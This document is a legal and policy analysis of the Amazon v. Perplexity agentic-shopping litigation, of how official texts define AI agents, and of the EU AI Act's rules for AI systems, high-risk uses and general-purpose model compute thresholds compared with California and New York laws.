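Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon on March 9, 2026, after calling the question close. She found that Comet entered customers' password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", and ordered Perplexity to keep out of them while the case continued. The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit* explains that a user's consent did not amount to Amazon's authorization, which Amazon had withdrawn. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes a description of her short order as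 "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the statute to this technology. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal.

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Another judge asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to Stockopedia. Tung's analogy is close to legal agency, since someone who is given a key and sent on an errand is the sender's agent. The analogy would have hurt Perplexity, because agents are liable for their own wrongs even when they commit them for someone else. Perplexity therefore had good reason to argue in court that the product it sold as an "agent" was a tool.

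### The Ninth Circuit's answer

On August 4 the three judges unanimously lifted the injunction. Smith wrote that "whoever" means a person and that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". He concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had used it to enter Amazon's computers, and that Perplexity had not entered them merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

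For the technical facts, he relied on a brief supporting Perplexity, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), which explained that only the browser communicates with a website's server. The 2016 case did not settle the matter because the court discussed only authorization and assumed that Power had accessed Facebook's computers.

Smith also reasoned that the anti-hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve real ambiguity against liability. And if Perplexity was trespassing, its customers might be guilty of helping. He thought Congress was unlikely to have intended that for people using a browser to shop. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. He also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, because its expert had identified only one security risk involving a shopping site, which was not Amazon.

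The reasoning about "whoever" is convincing but matters little here, because Amazon was suing a company, which counts as a person under the statute. The finding that Perplexity did not enter depends almost entirely on the route the data took. Someone who directs a burglar by telephone never enters the house either, yet most people would say she took part in the burglary. Perplexity's case differs because the user was allowed into the store and wanted the purchase Perplexity was helping with. That is a good reason for leniency, but it concerns authorization, which Smith did not reach.

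Differences between the laws involved help reconcile Workday's possible liability with Perplexity's success. In both cases, a vendor's software made choices that a customer had delegated. Discrimination law covers agents as well as employers, and Lin worried about leaving applicants without protection. Liability under the anti-hacking law depends on who entered a computer, and the Ninth Circuit did not want to risk making shoppers into criminals. A vendor could therefore be its customers' agent under the first law and merely the supplier of their tool under the second.

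### After the ruling

Companies can design products around this decision. WSGR, a law firm, advises operators of AI agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools visit. An assistant running in a browser on the operator's servers could make the same purchase of batteries, but the operator's computers would then be contacting Amazon's. Perplexity had already moved from its own Amazon accounts to the user's browser, although the opinion does not show that it did so for legal reasons. If other firms follow the advice, they will change their designs to stay within the decision, and Amazon will receive much the same traffic.

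Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The accusation matters because Smith had limited his decision to the record before him and left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that amounted to entry.

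That same weekend Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon told users in a popup that an unauthorized agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". It compared such assistants to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords.

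Contract law fits Amazon's complaint better than hacking law does. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that Congress did not design the anti-hacking statute for breaches of contractual duties, and Smith noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. But the ruling complicates a contract claim, because if the user is the one who accesses Amazon's store, the user is also the most obvious person to have broken the terms, and Amazon is unlikely to want to sue its own customers. To hold Perplexity liable, Amazon will need a contract with Perplexity or a legal theory that makes Perplexity responsible for its users' breaches.

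No appeals court has decided whether a shopping assistant must identify itself. Perplexity can argue that a person need not announce which software she uses to read a page. But if assistants can pass as people, a shop cannot enforce any rule about them, even a reasonable limit on how fast they place orders. Requiring them to identify themselves would let a large shop exclude every assistant except its own. The Ninth Circuit's opinion does not address liability in tort, so a customer whose assistant buys the wrong thing may still have a claim against the assistant's maker.

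### When "agent" helps to sell

Perplexity is alleged to have denied that its product was agentic. Many other companies have the opposite incentive, because relabeling a chatbot as an agent costs almost nothing and creates no new duty or permit requirement. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agentic AI really offered it. It used the term "agent washing" for renaming chatbots, assistants and software that repeats fixed steps. This is a rough estimate from a firm that sells advice to technology buyers.

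The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has brought cases over false claims about using AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000. Delphia had told clients that it used their data in an AI system that picked investments, but it had no such system. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a voice product for drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the product eliminated human order-taking, but most orders needed human help.

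Amazon says Perplexity passed software off as a person. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors made almost the reverse accusation when they charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that the true rate of automation was effectively zero and that contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere placed the orders by hand.

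None of these cases required a legal definition of AI, because each company had made a specific claim that investigators could check, such as that software completed a purchase without a person. The word "agent" by itself is harder to police, because a vendor whose chatbot can look up an order and send an email might honestly use it. But advertising can become evidence in a later dispute, as when Amazon quoted Perplexity's line about the efficient human shopper.

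### Official definitions of "AI agent"

Official documents published in 2026 have begun to describe AI agents. In January the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for comments on how to secure them. It described AI agent systems as able to plan and to take autonomous actions that affect real-world systems. The same month Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a governance framework for agentic AI, which it described as systems that plan across several steps to reach a set objective. Both documents are guidance, so a company that falls outside the wording escapes no legal duty. (The EU AI Act has no separate definition of an agent.)

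| Text | Main test | Online order form | Comet's Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, 1999 | Acts without a person's review | Covered | Covered where nobody reviews the step |
| NIST request, 2026 | Plans and acts autonomously | Not covered | Covered |
| Singapore framework, 2026 | Plans several steps toward an objective | Not covered | Covered |

The 1999 definition is broader because it was written to make automated contracts valid, and the same doubt about validity arises whether a contract is made through an order form that follows fixed rules or by an AI model. The newer descriptions focus on planning because they address the risk that a system will choose a harmful step nobody specified.

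If a legislature copied either approach into a law with expensive duties, its choice would affect which features companies argued about. Under the 1999 wording, a company could add a button that makes the user approve each purchase, then argue that a person had reviewed it. The button would matter less under the newer descriptions, because the Assistant would still have planned the search and chosen the product. A company would instead have to argue that its software follows a script, which is harder to maintain while advertising the software as an agent.

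## What counts as an "AI system" and as "high-risk" under the EU AI Act

Unlike the 2026 descriptions of AI agents, two terms in the EU AI Act carry expensive duties: "AI system" and "high-risk". The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops and sells it, must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. A provider owes none of this if its product is not an AI system, or is one but is not high-risk. (The general-purpose models behind chatbots have separate rules and thresholds.)

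For hiring software and similar products, these duties begin in December 2027. Until courts decide cases under the Act, companies have to rely on its text and on the European Commission's non-binding guidelines.

### The seven elements

Article 3(1) defines an AI system in one long sentence. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break it into seven elements:

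| Element | The Commission's reading | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software of any kind | No software |
| Designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy | Has some independence from human involvement | Tools that people operate entirely by hand |
| May exhibit adaptiveness | May go on learning in use, but need not | Nothing |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Has goals in its code, or goals that its behavior reveals | Almost nothing |
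| Infers how to generate outputs | Uses machine learning or encoded knowledge | Software that only follows rules people wrote |
| Outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Produces one of these four broad types | Little |
| Outputs can influence an environment | Has effects in the physical or digital world | Little |

The definition requires autonomy, but this condition is easy to meet. A system can meet it even if people type in all its inputs, as long as it produces an output that nobody specified exactly. Adaptiveness is optional, because under the definition a system "may" adapt but doesn't have to. A vendor therefore can't avoid the definition by freezing its model after training so that it never learns from new applicants. This leaves inference as the condition that separates AI from other software.

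The Act's definition of an AI system follows one that the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, revised in 2023. The two are nearly identical on objectives, inference and outputs. The OECD says in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in autonomy and adaptiveness. The EU moved both traits into the definition itself, and the Commission treats some autonomy as necessary. But the Commission requires so little autonomy that the two definitions probably cover much the same software.

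### Four kinds of software that the Commission excludes

According to Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a system can infer because its developers used machine learning, or because they encoded knowledge from which it draws conclusions. The recital contrasts this with "simpler traditional software systems" and with rules that people alone have defined. From this the Commission derives four exclusions:

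1. Systems that improve or speed up established optimization methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission concedes that they can infer, but says they do not go beyond basic data processing. It takes many years of established use as a sign of this. One example is a weather model in which machine learning approximates the physics of clouds.
2. Basic data processing, which involves no learning, reasoning or modeling at any stage. Examples are a database filter, an ordinary spreadsheet and a dashboard that charts sales without recommending anything.
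3. Classical heuristics, meaning rules of thumb for finding a good solution. The Commission's example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores positions with a formula people wrote.
4. Simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast. This may technically count as machine learning, but the Commission excludes it because a basic statistical rule could perform as well.

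These reasons fit the Act poorly. The test in Article 3(1) is whether a system infers, with no exception for old methods or weak results. Under the fourth exclusion, a large neural network that forecasts no better than an average would apparently fall outside the Act until its developers improved it. A vendor could then argue that its product performs too poorly to count as AI. Uber argued similarly when it cited a red light its car had run as evidence that it needed no permit.

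The guidelines are also inconsistent. They list search and optimization among AI techniques, yet exclude a chess program that works by searching. They count early medical expert systems as AI in one passage but refer to "non-AI medical device expert systems" in another. Lawmakers weakened the case for a broad exclusion in July 2026, when they added to the Act a list of technologies for the bodies that assess AI products. The list includes AI systems "based on search and optimisation".

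The sentence about regression matters most because it can be read in two ways. A regression is a formula whose weights a computer fits to past data. On the broader reading, the Commission excluded every product built on such a formula. That would include the logistic regressions banks have long used to score borrowers, even though credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list. On the narrower reading, it excluded only software that helps to solve an optimization problem faster. The narrower reading seems better because it fits both detailed examples, the weather model and a satellite network that allocates bandwidth. But a bank or a recruiter can cite the sentence itself, and the remark about long-established use, to support the broader reading.

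The argument for the exclusions is that a definition based on inference alone could cover a trend line in a spreadsheet. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically and says no list can settle every case. This is sensible advice for a regulator, but it gives companies little certainty when they decide what to build.

### One applicant and three rankers

Suppose a vendor wants to build software that ranks new job applicants. It has records of people a hotel chain hired, including which of them did well, and can build the software in three ways.

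The first uses boosted trees, a machine-learning method that combines hundreds of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The second uses logistic regression to estimate the probability *p* that an applicant will do well:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

*z* = −3 + 0.41 × years of experience + 0.78 if certified − 0.62 if there is a career gap

For the third, the vendor divides those weights by 0.2, rounds them and prints a table that gives 2 points for each year, 4 for a certificate and minus 3 for a gap. The software only adds up the points.

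Ana has five years' experience, a certificate and a career gap. Bruno has four years, a certificate and no gap.

| | Ana | Bruno | Ana without the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *z* | −0.79 | −0.58 | −0.17 |
| *p* | 31% | 36% | 46% |
| Points | 11 | 12 | 14 |

The regression and the table both put Bruno first, and in both, Ana loses her place because of the gap. Rounding could change the order only of applicants whose scores are very close. Boosted trees might learn that a gap matters less for experienced people, but if managers in the past marked such applicants down, the trees would probably learn that too.

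The boosted trees are an AI system on any reading. The regression is one only on the narrower reading of the guidelines. Although the points table resembles basic data processing, it does not meet that exclusion's requirement that there was no learning or modeling at any stage, because the vendor got its points from a model. This also means that people alone did not define the rules. Copying the weights into a table should therefore not take the ranker outside the Act if the regression was inside it.

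This would be hard to prove. If a hotel manager had chosen 2, 4 and minus 3 from experience, the same table would be ordinary software. Only the vendor's development files would show where the numbers came from, and a vendor that believes it sells ordinary software has no duty under the Act to keep those files.

Ana is in much the same position under all three. Discrimination and data protection law can help her whichever method the vendor uses, but the AI Act's requirements for data checks and human oversight depend on the method. That difference has some justification, because anyone can read three weights and see that a career gap counts against applicants, while hundreds of trees are much harder to inspect. A vendor that switched from trees to regression would be redesigning its system to fall outside the Act, but the new system might still be easier for applicants to challenge.

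### Listed uses and intended purpose

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as some medical devices do, or a safety component of such a product. It can also have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Recruitment is on the list, so the hotel's ranker is high-risk if it is an AI system.

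The European Commission explained the high-risk category in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on May 19. It extended the consultation to July 23 and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor. No final version had appeared by early December.

Under the draft, whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, and a person's involvement in the decision "has no effect on the classification". Software sold for ranking applicants is therefore covered however much weight the hotel gives its score, whereas giving the score little weight is the easiest way to avoid New York's hiring law.

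Other boundaries are easier to avoid by redesigning the system. A camera system that follows a suspect by comparing his gait with a stored profile uses biometric data. If it follows him by his blue jacket instead, it falls outside the biometric categories, although he may feel equally watched. Similarly, software that infers emotions from someone's typing rhythm uses biometric data, but software that infers them from the words does not. These distinctions reflect the Act's focus on bodily data. Changing the input also changes what the system can learn, since a jacket identifies a man only while he wears it.

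The draft is less convincing on credit. It counts sole traders as natural persons, and scoring the credit of natural persons is on the high-risk list. Yet in one of its examples, a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business is not high-risk because it uses only business data. A sole trader is personally liable for her business debts, so a lender that uses only business data can still be judging whether she will repay.

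### Terms of service that exclude high-risk uses

Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider of a versatile product might therefore prohibit hiring uses in its terms of service while still selling the product to recruiters.

Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the product's examples or positioning promote them. Any limit must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. The FDA used similar reasoning when it disregarded WHOOP's disclaimers and relied on the company's references to "medical-grade" insights.

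An AI office assistant that can draft letters and rank résumés is high-risk if its website says it can do "any office task". It is also high-risk if its terms forbid using it for hiring but a demonstration video shows it producing a shortlist of candidates. If every page forbids that use and every example is about letters, it is probably not high-risk, even though it will still rank résumés when asked. The draft requires the provider to describe the system consistently but not to disable résumé ranking, so a provider can probably still avoid the high-risk classification by relabeling the system thoroughly.

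A vendor that thoroughly excludes hiring uses gives up advertising to recruiters. If a hotel uses the assistant for hiring despite the exclusion, it may change the assistant's intended purpose and so become the provider, with all the provider's duties. The vendor, as the original provider, would ordinarily have to hand over technical documents and help the hotel comply. The Act excuses the vendor from this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. The hotel would then have to explain how the assistant works without any right to the information.

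A court might not accept the Commission's whole argument. The Act distinguishes the intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and a provider could object that the draft turns foreseeable uses into intended ones because nobody ruled them out. The Commission can answer that a company advertising a tool for every use has specified hiring as one of them.

### The high-risk filter

Even a system with a listed purpose can escape. Under Article 6(3), the high-risk filter, a provider may judge that its system is not high-risk if it meets any one of four conditions. The European Commission reads them narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights:

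| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents in fixed folders | Labeling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished report | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit decisions with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
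| Preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a result in the case |

In all four, the system should not materially influence the decision. The meaning of "materially" is open to dispute, as it is in Colorado's new law, but the examples narrow it considerably. Scoring or ranking the material behind a decision is unlikely to count as a narrow procedural task. A provider cannot qualify merely by requiring a person to approve the output.

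A system that profiles people never qualifies for the filter. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or health. The hotel's ranker predicts how well Ana will do her job, so it profiles her and does not qualify. The exception also protects people other than applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for inconsistencies in past recruitment decisions, which might satisfy the third condition, but it remains high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Simply sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

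For hiring software, then, the filter mainly exempts clerical functions such as reading scanned forms or finding duplicates. A vendor of software that ranks applicants would do better to argue that its product is not an AI system or is not sold for hiring.

### Who has to tell the authorities

Providers apply the filter themselves, with no official approval beforehand. A provider that uses it must write down its assessment before selling the system, including why the system does no profiling, and register the system in an EU database. The two other exits leave no such trace:

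| Provider's position | Written assessment | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| The product is not an AI system | Not required | Not required |
| It is an AI system without a listed purpose | Not required | Not required |
| It has a listed purpose but passes the filter | Required | Required |

A cautious provider that relies on the filter thus becomes visible to regulators, while one that decides its product is not an AI system does not. The New York comptroller found the same weakness in the city's reviews, which covered only companies that had posted audits. European inspectors who chose whom to inspect from the database would miss a ranking tool whose vendor calls it traditional statistics.

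Authorities can evaluate a system that a provider has classified as not high-risk, and can order the provider to comply. If they find that the provider misclassified the system to circumvent the rules, they can also fine it. This anti-circumvention rule is limited because the authority must first learn that the system exists and then show why the provider classified it as it did. Ford's emails about its rear seats were evidence of its motive. A company that has written a plausible assessment, or had no duty to write one, may leave less such evidence.

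### Systems divided into modules or agents

A vendor could also split its ranker into modules. One might turn résumés into text, another extract each applicant's skills, a third compare those skills with the job's requirements, and a fourth draft a shortlist. The vendor could then claim that the first two perform narrow procedural tasks and that none of the four makes the decision.

The European Commission answers in the draft that "split architectures are assessed as a whole". If the modules' combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, they form one high-risk system, and a module that would pass the filter alone loses its exemption. The same applies to AI agents that work through linked steps toward a high-risk purpose. (The new list of technologies includes "Agentic AI".)

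In the American gunstock cases of the 1890s, the result depended on who imported the parts and whether they arrived together. Under the Commission's draft, it depends on function. A module stays exempt only if it is "genuinely separable" and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the case. Read literally, this would deny the exemption to the module that turns résumés into text, because its output feeds the ranking. Yet the Act gives a system that turns unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. The Commission probably means to exempt a text converter sold on its own and to include one built into a ranker, but it could say so more plainly.

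It is also unclear who is responsible for the combination if the hotel buys the four modules from four vendors and connects them itself. It would most naturally be the hotel, since it chose the combination's purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the AI supply chain.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Among other changes, it postponed the duties for the uses in Annex III from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that one standard, on quality management, had come out that month and that the rest were still in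 development.

The Omnibus kept registration for systems that use the filter but removed two items from the form, the provider's short summary of its reasons and the list of countries where the system is available. The public entry still names the condition the provider relies on, but the provider's reasons for thinking it applies are now only in the full assessment, which national authorities can request and applicants cannot. The change seems to save providers little, since they must write the assessment anyway.

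A clarified grace period could matter more. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. According to the amendment's preamble, one unit is enough to qualify the whole model, so a vendor that lawfully sells a single copy of its ranker on December 1, 2027 could keep selling the same version to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements. As with Citroen's loose pearls, the result depends on the product's condition on one date. Vendors will have a reason to release early, then to postpone improvements or describe them as minor. The exemption may not last long for software that needs frequent retraining, but a points table could stay the same for years.

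The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes. For example, elevator software that groups passengers by floor would not be a safety component, but software that detects someone in the doorway would. Any component whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, regardless of its stated purpose, so manufacturers have less room to avoid the definition by calling a safety feature a convenience. AI in machinery, including industrial robots, will mostly follow separate machinery rules that the Commission must write by August 2028.

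One new prohibition depends on more than a system's intended purpose. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies even to a provider that never intended this use if the system's design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. Excluding this use in the terms of service would not exempt an image generator that readily produces such images, though a similar exclusion might keep the office assistant that ranks résumés from being classed as high-risk.

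### Documented and predicted gaming

The high-risk duties have not started, so no authority has been able to enforce them against a misclassified system. Changing a ranker's algorithm, splitting it into modules and selling one copy before the deadline are possible ways to avoid the duties, predicted from the text. When it explains the rule on modules, the Commission mentions circumvention as a risk but does not name a company that has tried it.

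Consistently relabeling a system's purpose is the most likely response, since WHOOP and Earkick both relied on relabeling under other laws. Nvidia's redesigned chips are a weaker precedent for changing a ranker's algorithm, because a laboratory can test a chip's score. A vendor that replaces boosted trees with regression relies on one ambiguous sentence in guidelines that do not bind courts.

Such a vendor would also have to be careful about its advertising. The definition depends on how a system works, not on how it is advertised, but a vendor that sells an "AI-powered" ranker in Lisbon will have to explain that label if it tells Portuguese inspectors that the product is only a regression.

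## What counts as a general-purpose or frontier AI model

A vendor of hiring software can argue that its product is not an AI system. The developer of a large language model can't, so it is more likely to dispute the model's size. The EU AI Act and two American state laws measure size by training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Unlike a drone's weight, this number can't be determined by inspecting the finished product. The developer calculates it from its own records, and the rules let it leave some operations out.

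### Two thresholds in the EU

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Listing the tasks proved impractical, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an indicative test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

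The second threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is a hundred times higher and is set in the Act itself. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The provider must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

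The lower threshold is only a starting point, as the Commission's own examples show:

| Model | Training compute | Meets the indicative test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 | Yes | Likely |
| Transcribes speech | 10^24 | Yes, it produces text | No, if it does nothing else well |
| Writes songs from prompts | 10^24 | Yes, it sings lyrics | No, if it does nothing else well |
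| Plays chess | 10^24 | No | No |
| Small language model with few abilities | 10^22 | No | No |

Conversely, a model below 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The examples are not entirely consistent with the test, because one applies it to a model that sharpens images, while the only images the test mentions are those made from text.

The provider's description of the model matters much less here than for high-risk systems. A broadly capable language model sold "for customer service only" can still do other tasks, and the definition applies regardless of how the provider puts it on the market.

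The Commission set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP because the Act's preamble refers to models with at least a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its consultation draft had proposed 10^22, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the smaller models in its sample, which academics and nonprofits had trained for research, were unrepresentative. A model can still meet the compute threshold without having a billion parameters, or the reverse. One model in the final sample has 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on a very large amount of text. Another has 3.8 billion parameters and took only 7.5 × 10^22.

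### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier models", broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's upper threshold. Developers of these models must publish a report when they release one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

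New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments, it closely resembles California's law and uses the same compute threshold and revenue figure.

The developer of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore faces the EU's heaviest duties for models and none under either state law. The revenue test also means that companies with equally powerful models can have different duties. A startup could raise billions, train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sell very little in its first year. It would have to report on the model but would not have to publish the framework. An established company couldn't escape the publication duty by moving its laboratory into a small subsidiary, because California adds up the revenue of affiliates. The test spares small firms the cost of writing a framework, but a company's sales are a poor measure of what its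 model can do.

### Working out the number

For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute with a short formula:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. The 6 covers about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to work out how the parameters should change. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

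6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 63 times the EU's lower threshold and 63% of the upper one. The provider would owe the basic duties but not those for systemic risk.

The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. In a sparse model, most parameters are unused for any given token. DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. Using the smaller figure and V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A dense model with the same total number of parameters, trained on as many tokens, would have taken about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

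A developer can also start from its hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*N* is the number of chips, *L* the time in seconds, *H* each chip's peak speed and *U* the share of that speed the chips reached. The European Commission applies this formula to an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours at a peak of 300 trillion operations per second. It assumes that *U* was 50% and gets roughly 10^23 FLOP (1.08 × 10^23 before rounding). At 40%, the result would be 8.6 × 10^22, which is below the threshold. A developer should know *U* for its own chips better than the Commission does, but an outsider checking the developer's compute figure has to guess it.

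All operations count equally, whatever their precision, so a developer can't reduce the count by training with numbers that have fewer bits. The American score for chips, by contrast, depends on how many bits are in the numbers they process.

### What goes into the count

The Commission uses two accounting rules. For ordinary general-purpose models, it counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, it counts nearly everything that adds to the model's capabilities:

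| Computation | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other parameter updates | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer reuses or merges | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
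| Training a separate model to score the main model's answers | No |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | No |

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. If an experiment in generating data fails and the developer discards the results, none of that computation counts. The distinction makes sense in principle because the rejected samples helped the developer find the good ones, but a developer that dislikes a batch could relabel it in its records as a failed experiment and start again.

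SB 53's definition is much shorter. It counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, but doesn't specify whether compute used to generate synthetic data counts. A developer whose total is close to 10^26 operations could reasonably argue either way.

The EU guidelines also accept that estimates will be imprecise. A provider may use any method if, in its best judgment, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If it reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true amount could be as high as

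8 × 10^24 × 1.3 = 1.04 × 10^25

which is over the threshold. Any reported figure above about 7.7 × 10^24 leaves this possibility open. The margin doesn't raise the legal limit to 1.3 × 10^25, because the Act refers to the compute actually used. But a provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 has no reason to notify anyone. It must document its assumptions, and these would help an inspector tell an honest estimate from one that always rounded down.

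### Does distillation count?

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "parent". The student can acquire much of the parent's ability with a small fraction of the compute, so it matters a great deal whether the compute used to train the parent also counts.

According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), developers of distilled or quantized models must count the compute that went into the original model. (Quantizing a model means storing its parameters with less precision, so that it takes less compute to run.) For distilled models, this contradicts the annex to the Commission's guidelines, published in July 2025, which lists compute used to train parent models among the things that a provider need not include. The summary is probably right about quantized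 models, because they reuse the original's parameters and the annex counts the compute used to train any reused parameters.

The parent's contribution is not entirely free, since the work of generating private training data counts toward the upper threshold. Suppose a parent that uses a trillion parameters per token writes 2 trillion tokens for a student with 8 billion parameters:

- Writing the data: 2 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP.
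- Training the student: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

The total is about 4.1 × 10^24, well below 10^25, even if the parent took 10^26. Only the second figure appears to count toward the lower threshold, and it falls just short of 10^23, so the student would not be a general-purpose model based on compute alone. But a versatile model qualifies whatever its compute, so the provider would have to rely on the student being narrow.

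A company that distills its own model may also have trouble showing that the student is a separate model. The guidelines treat everything a provider does after the first large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and they name distillation as one technique that makes models hard to separate. The Commission could therefore say that the student is part of a parent model that already poses systemic risk. That position is hard to reconcile with the annex, which excludes the parent's training even if the parent and the student are the same model. An unrelated company that distills the parent has a better claim to have made a separate model.

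New York's legislature dealt with the problem more directly in the bill it passed in June 2025, before the governor's amendments. The bill covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing costs exceeded $5 million.

### Lawful choices that move a model across the line

The 70-billion-parameter model shows how much depends on ordinary engineering decisions. Suppose a larger model generates 5 trillion tokens, and the developer selects half a trillion of them to include in the 15 trillion training tokens. Generating text takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. If the larger model has 400 billion parameters, generating the 5 trillion tokens takes about 2 × (400 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12), or 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

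| Choice | Counted compute | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| 25 trillion tokens of ordinary text | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 15 trillion tokens, including the private synthetic text | 1.03 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The same, but a 100-billion-parameter model writes the samples | 7.3 × 10^24 | No |
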